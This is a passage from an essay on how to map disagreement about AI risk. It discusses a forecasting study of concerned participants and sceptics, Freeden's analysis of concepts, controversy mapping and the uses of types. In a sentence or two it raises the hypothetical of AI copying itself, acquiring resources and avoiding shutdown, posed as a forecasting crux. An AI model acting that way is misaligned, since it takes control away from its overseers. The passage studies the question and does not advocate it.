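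The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

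During the study, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The arguments contributed little to even this small convergence. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

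The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The gap is hard to close because the answer to a forecasting question narrows it, on average, only if the two sides disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the other gives it almost none, and both think a yes is as likely as a no on a question about AI in 2030. A yes would raise the first person's estimate to 30%, a no would lower it to 10%, and the second person's would stay near zero. The gap would average 20 points, the same as now. Suppose instead that the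 worried person gives a yes a 75% chance, and would move to 24% after a yes and 8% after a no, while the sceptic gives a yes only a 25% chance. An onlooker who splits the difference, giving a yes a 50% chance, would expect a gap of 16 points. But in the institute's previous tournament, in 2022, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years, which left few questions that could narrow the gap in this way.

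The two groups' longer-term forecasts suggest that they disagreed mostly about how quickly AI would change the world. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a range of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

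The label misleads about policy too. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance. The institute's definition of catastrophe also matters, because it covered only extinction and a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If AI permanently took power from eight billion people but kept them comfortable, this would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition but not by the institute's.

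The groups also had different habits of reasoning. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. These habits resemble the temperament described in the Cosmos Institute's guide, but the institute didn't establish whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, that trust may result from its worry rather than cause it.

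The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how AI researchers in general would behave. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament also failed to move either side much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried such a collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated.

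The sceptics said that evidence of dangerous behaviour in the real world would shift their views. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence of that kind, although a break-in doesn't by itself show that AI can copy itself and escape shutdown. Nobody has reported asking the same 22 people again.

Later researchers have looked for cruxes in other ways. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one changes the probability of the next. *Why They Disagree* (2025) applies an automated method to what prominent guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, to extract the question each debate depends on. Like the institute's project, it finds that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

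That conclusion may partly reflect the subject matter. The podcast study covers extinction, jobs and human relationships as risks, and discussing risks naturally involves making forecasts. Bristow and colleagues, who compared safety researchers with ethics researchers, did find a difference in values.

### What "freedom" means

Profiles and cruxes both depend on people meaning the same thing by the same words. The British political theorist Michael Freeden developed a method for cases where they don't, most fully in *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996). He treats an ideology as an arrangement of concepts. A word such as "liberty" has many possible meanings, and the concepts around it in an ideology determine which one it has there.

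An ideology can't lose its *core* concepts without becoming a different ideology. *Adjacent* concepts give the core a more definite meaning. *Peripheral* concepts link the core to the policies and events of the day, and can change with them. Liberty is at the core of liberalism, for example, but liberals with different adjacent concepts have wanted different laws. Those who placed private property next to liberty understood it mainly as freedom from interference. Around 1900, Britain's "new liberals" placed welfare next to it instead. They argued that a sick or hungry person wasn't really free, so a state pension could increase liberty.

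Andreessen and McCord both value freedom and distrust central control of AI, so most maps of the debate would put them close together on regulation. But they link freedom to different things. Andreessen links it to markets and abundance. He thinks people become freer as technology gives them more options, and that the main threat comes from those who obstruct builders. McCord links freedom to judgement. If a woman lets an AI assistant choose her job, her vote and her husband, she is freer by Andreessen's standard, because she has a powerful new tool that nobody forced on her, but less free by McCord's, because she no longer decides for herself. Their agreement about licences for AI models is peripheral to their views, and they might disagree about a proposal to keep such assistants out of schools.

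The method also helps place companies that borrow other people's language. When OpenAI promises to preserve "individual agency and freedom", a reader can check which concepts accompany the promise. If freedom mostly means access to powerful tools, the company's position is closer to Andreessen's, and if it includes the ability to manage without them, it is closer to McCord's. The method can also describe the change from e/acc to the Tech Right. Opposition to regulation, a peripheral concept, remained, while the nation replaced energy use as a core concept.

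Pessimists and present-harm critics also use "risk" differently. Pessimists associate it with irreversibility and ask how likely humanity is to lose everything, while critics of present harms associate it with accountability and ask who gets hurt and who is held responsible. Both groups could support a law that requires companies to publish a "risk assessment", then disagree about what the assessment should cover.

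The drawback is that the analyst has to decide which concepts are core and which are peripheral. Freeden worked with traditions that had produced a century or more of books and speeches, so he could see which concepts lasted. E/acc has existed for about four years. One careful reader could place energy use at its core and another at its edge, and there may not be enough texts to settle the question.

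### Starting from the quarrel

Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, works in a tradition that goes back to the French sociologist Bruno Latour. He taught students to map scientific and technical disputes without deciding beforehand who the parties were or what they were arguing about. A researcher picks a dispute and collects documents from it, such as news stories, scientific papers, posts and court filings. The researcher records who makes which claims, whom they cite or attack, and which objects they argue over, then draws the connections and looks for any camps, which may differ from one dispute to the next.

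Marres and her colleagues applied this approach to AI in *Shaping AI*, a project with teams in Britain, Canada, France and Germany. The British team asked experts from various fields which AI controversies mattered, then studied who had taken part in several of them on Twitter. One concerned DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. In 2015 the hospitals gave the company about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app for detecting kidney injury, and in 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the hospitals had failed to comply with the law. Those with a stake in the dispute included patients, kidney doctors, managers and regulators. They didn't need an opinion about superintelligence to take part, so a map showing only pessimists and accelerationists would leave them out.

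Controversy mapping has limits too. It misses people who leave no documents, who may well include the remote drivers in Mexico. Online data also reflects the platform it comes from, and Marres has stressed that a researcher can mistake a platform's effects for features of the dispute. If ten accounts wrote 900 of the 1,000 posts about a dispute, a map that counts posts will make those ten accounts nearly the whole controversy. An algorithm that promotes angry posts will also exaggerate the hostility. The researcher doesn't assign the camps, but she still decides where the dispute begins and ends.

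*Social cartography*, which Rolland Paulston developed in comparative education in the 1990s, relies more on interpretation. The mapmaker reads the texts in a debate and arranges their positions on a page to show which assumptions they share. She includes her own position and treats the map as one possible view. A cartography of AI in universities might compare people who want to adopt it, people who refuse to use it, and people who use it in the hope of changing how companies develop it. For each position, the mapmaker asks what it gets right, what it overlooks and what would make it fail. Refusal fails if companies don't notice it, and attempts to change AI from within fail if companies co-opt their critics. By asking these questions, the mapmaker examines every position more critically than she would if she presented one as the sensible middle, but she can still be less critical of her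 own.

### The case for keeping types

The table compares these methods with types. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Method | Ease of use | Accuracy about individuals | Ability to predict | Speed of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Easy to learn and remember | Low | Fair for typical cases, poor for mixed ones | Slow for the types, fast for lists of who fits them |
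| Issue profiles | Easy to read one at a time, hard to compare many | High on the issues included | Good on those issues, unknown on others | Fast, but easy to correct one answer at a time |
| Cruxes | Slow and expensive | High for the people who take part | States in advance what should change someone's mind | Each question expires when its answer is known |
| Freeden's method | Requires a lot of reading | High for texts, lower for people who write little | Useful when a new issue divides allies | Slow at the core, fast at the edge |
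| Controversy maps | Require data and technical skill | High for one dispute | Weak beyond that dispute | Fast |

Types are the least accurate way to describe people's positions, but the only one most readers will remember. Nobody can hold 32 profiles in mind while reading a newspaper, let alone 512. Suppose knowing someone's type lets a reader guess each answer to the guide's five questions with 80% accuracy. She will get four right on average, compared with two and a half if she tosses a coin. If her errors are unrelated, she will get all five right only about a third of the time. A full profile would correct the one answer she gets wrong on average, but someone would first have to ask each person all five questions.

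A writer can often get most of both advantages by naming the nearest type and then the exceptions. "Melanie Mitchell is close to the present-harm critics, but she grants that existential risk is possible" is short enough to remember, and it shows where the type doesn't fit her. The method works badly when the exceptions outnumber the matches. Amodei, for example, would need so many exceptions that a profile is simpler.

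Grouping people into types can also capture information that a list of their opinions leaves out. Justen argues that people who hold AI worldviews form groups with their own status hierarchies, which tend to divide people into insiders and outsiders. Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute found that for both concerned and sceptical participants, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though some may simply follow their friends. Either way, knowing whose judgement a researcher trusts, as well as what she thinks now, would help predict what she will believe in 2030.
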